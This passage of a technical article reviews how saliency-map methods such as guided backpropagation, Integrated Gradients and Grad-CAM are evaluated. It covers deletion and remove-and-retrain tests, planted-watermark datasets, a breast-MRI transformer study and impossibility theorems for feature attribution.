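Explaining the difference between two logits helps guided backpropagation only partly, because the rule still deletes negative signals during the backward pass. In the earlier example with sixteen filters, guided backpropagation gave classes A and B the same map, (2.41, 0). Starting the backward pass from logit A minus logit B gives (6.24, −1.41), and starting from B minus A gives (6.24, 1.41). These maps differ, and the second pixel has the correct sign in both. But the true gradients are (0, −2.83) and (0, 2.83), so the first pixel, which guided backpropagation marks most strongly, has no effect on the difference.

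### Removing pixels

Deletion tests compare a map with the network's behaviour by hiding the pixels the map ranks highest and measuring how far the output falls. Guided backpropagation can do well on these tests even though its maps don't depend on the class, as it did when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked regions. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that a pixel gets a high score if it feeds many active units, so removing it disrupts whatever the network computes from those units.

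Researchers usually explain only the top class, which also makes the test easier. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, a method that always ranks the cat's pixels first gets a perfect score if the class being explained is "cat" and a very poor one if it is "dog". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) also points out that deletion tests don't measure whether an explanation distinguishes a class from a similar one. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) adds weight randomization to its deletion and localisation tests, on the grounds that a method can score well on both and still be largely independent of the network.

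The added function can also mislead a deletion test. In the altered three-pixel network, changing the third pixel from 1 to 0 lowers both logits by 5, so a test based on logits would score a map higher for marking a pixel that never affects the decision. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A photograph with most of its pixels missing looks unlike anything the network saw in training, and this alone can lower accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not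 from lost information.

Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), trains new networks on images without the highest-ranked pixels, here five networks for each setting. The CIFAR-10 comparison of RectGrad with other methods used the same type of test. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ImageNet. Lower accuracy is better because the removed pixels are the ones the method ranked as most important. VarGrad, which Adebayo and colleagues had used earlier, scores each pixel by how much its value varies between the maps of several noisy copies of the image.

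| Ranking | 10% of pixels removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7% | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 72.9% | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 72.9% | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| VarGrad with the gradient | 69.2% | 10.4% |
| VarGrad with guided backpropagation | 69.7% | 14.9% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation are no better than random. In their figures, however, guided backpropagation slightly beat random on all three datasets when they removed only 10% of the pixels. They also ranked pixels by signed scores, which puts strongly negative pixels last. All three methods did slightly better than random when they squared the scores first, so that only the size counted, which means the poor results are partly due to how signs were treated.

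As Sixt and colleagues note, the test doesn't separate methods that respond to the class from methods that ignore it, because Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation both do worse than random. The VarGrad results show this more clearly. Like SmoothGrad, VarGrad can't restore class information that guided backpropagation has lost. Yet on Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species, VarGrad applied to guided backpropagation lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 5.2%, more than any other method tested. VarGrad applied to the gradient lowered it to 9.2%.

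Another result on Birdsnap suggests that the test measures more than the loss of important pixels. With plain guided backpropagation, accuracy rose from 55.5% to 59.8% as the share of removed pixels increased from 50% to 90%. The pixels left at 90% are a subset of those left at 50%, so they can't contain more information about colour. The most likely explanation is that the pattern of missing pixels traces the bird's outline, and the new networks learn to use it.

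The shape of the removed area strongly affects accuracy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of choosing which pixels to remove without using a network. On another set of bird photographs, removing a random 90% of the pixels left an accuracy of 62%, but removing a single random rectangle of the same area left only 5%. Scattered pixels are easy to fill in from their neighbours, while a missing rectangle may cover the whole bird. When Song and colleagues blurred saliency maps before the test, the result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing also improved one method's result on CIFAR-10, whereas with Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were removed.

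Blurring can't add information about the network to a map. Song and colleagues use two-pixel images, in which the first pixel alone determines the label, to illustrate what can go wrong. One network yields the map (2, 1) and another yields (1, 2). Replacing each map with its sum, 3, at the first pixel and slightly less than 3 at the second gives the same result for both networks. The new map therefore contains no information about either network, but the test always removes the first pixel and gives the map the best possible score.

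### Planting the right answer

Researchers can also build a dataset so that the correct explanation is known, as in the earlier experiments with hospital tags. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) argues for this over checking whether a map marks the expected object, because the network may not rely on that object. Its simulations control what the network relies on, such as two boxes that identify a letter.

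Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used the approach to test deconvolution and four other methods on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the dataset, they placed a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second version, they placed it on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and in a third they left it out. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. AUROC measures how well a network separates the classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

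Clark and colleagues then measured how strongly each map marked the watermarked area. For every method, whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, and subtracting the map of the clean image from the map of the watermarked one left little but the watermark.

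This is a more realistic test of training-label sensitivity than shuffling every label, because only the relationship between the watermark and the class differs. The maps hardly differed, although the networks behaved differently. Some of the marking may still be correct, because networks that had never seen a watermark did worse on watermarked images (0.85 instead of 0.90 on the test set from the first version), so the watermark did affect their output. A network can also use an uninformative watermark to infer what lies underneath it. Clark and colleagues expect a good map to mark features that are informative about the class, which is different from requiring it to mark the features the network responds to. Their experiment did not include the plain gradient or guided backpropagation.

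### How the choice of test changes the ranking

A study of breast MRI scans shows that a deletion test can easily mislead. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a vision transformer to classify scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They compared seven explanation methods on 116 test scans. For each method, they hid patches of the scan in the order given by its map and recorded the area under the network's confidence curve. A smaller area means that confidence fell faster.

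The result depended on how the patches were hidden. Painting them black gave an area of 0.355 for a random order and between 0.346 and 0.358 for the explanation methods, so the test barely separated any method from a random order. Blocking the patches inside the transformer's attention step, which removes them from the calculation without creating an unnatural image, gave 0.512 for a random order and 0.336 for the best methods. The ranking of the two best methods also changed with how the patches were hidden.

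They also measured what the methods lose without class information. For each method that explains a particular class, they made a second version by averaging its maps over all three classes.

| Method | Explains the class | Averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |

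Grad-CAM lost most of its advantage over the random order, and Gradient Attention Rollout lost more than a third. The other two methods in the table, which combine the same gradients with the network's activations or attention in other ways, lost almost nothing. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of class-specific methods' lead comes from access to class information, and that comparisons should separate the two kinds of map. But besides averaging, the second versions also used absolute gradients instead of discarding negative values. The network was right on only 57% of the scans, and the study doesn't cover the three basic backpropagation maps.

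This is some of the most direct evidence on how class sensitivity relates to faithfulness. For certain methods, removing class sensitivity made the maps much less faithful by this measure, but maps without it still did better than the random order.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some methods have mathematical guarantees, but these don't ensure faithfulness either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its average output for a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, each pixel gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which scores each input by its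 average contribution across many combinations of inputs.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one pixel becomes slightly brighter. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible class of networks, no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can be guaranteed to do better than guessing. If, in the worst case, the rule recognises a share s of the networks whose output rises, it recognises at most 1 − s of those whose output falls.

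A single-pixel example shows why. Let the pixel's value be 1 and the baseline 0. Model 1 is the straight line f(x) = x. Model 2 rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. By completeness, the score must equal f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. But brightening the pixel slightly raises the output of Model 1 and, if the line continues past x = 1, lowers the output of Model 2. The score misses this difference because it reflects the whole path from the baseline, not just the model's behavior near the image.

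The gradient is 1 for Model 1 and −1 for Model 2, so it gives the correct answer. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always gives the correct answer if the change is small enough, but this guarantee does not extend to larger changes. They also tested several methods on image classifiers by changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to chance.

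The theorem concerns what a user can infer without knowing more about the network, so it doesn't mean that these methods are always wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network many times on altered inputs. Chaszczewicz likewise argues that no check can validate a saliency method independently of the task. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual features.

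### A different question for the same map

Zheng and colleagues interpret a guided backpropagation map as showing which input information the network uses, rather than scoring how much each pixel matters. If they are right, identical maps for "cat" and "dog" are not a flaw, because the same information is available to both logits.

They tested this by feeding maps back into the network as input images. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, they rescaled each guided map to the brightness range of its image and compared the map's contributions to the class score with the image's. The scores fell into two clusters. The network classified images correctly more often when their maps led to nearly the same contributions as the images themselves.

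This may help to flag unreliable predictions, but it only weakly supports their reading of the maps. A method that returned the photograph itself as its map would get a perfect score, because the network would receive the same input. The score therefore shows that a map contains enough information for the decision, but not that it leaves out what the network does not use.

Earlier work cited by Sixt and colleagues also counts against this reading. It showed that convolutional networks often rely on texture more than shape, so they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. If modified backpropagation maps showed the information that the network uses, they would be expected to emphasise texture in such images, but they mainly highlight contours. A better test would erase everything the map leaves dark and check whether the activations in the last convolutional layer stay the same,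 then repeat the check after erasing only what the map marks.
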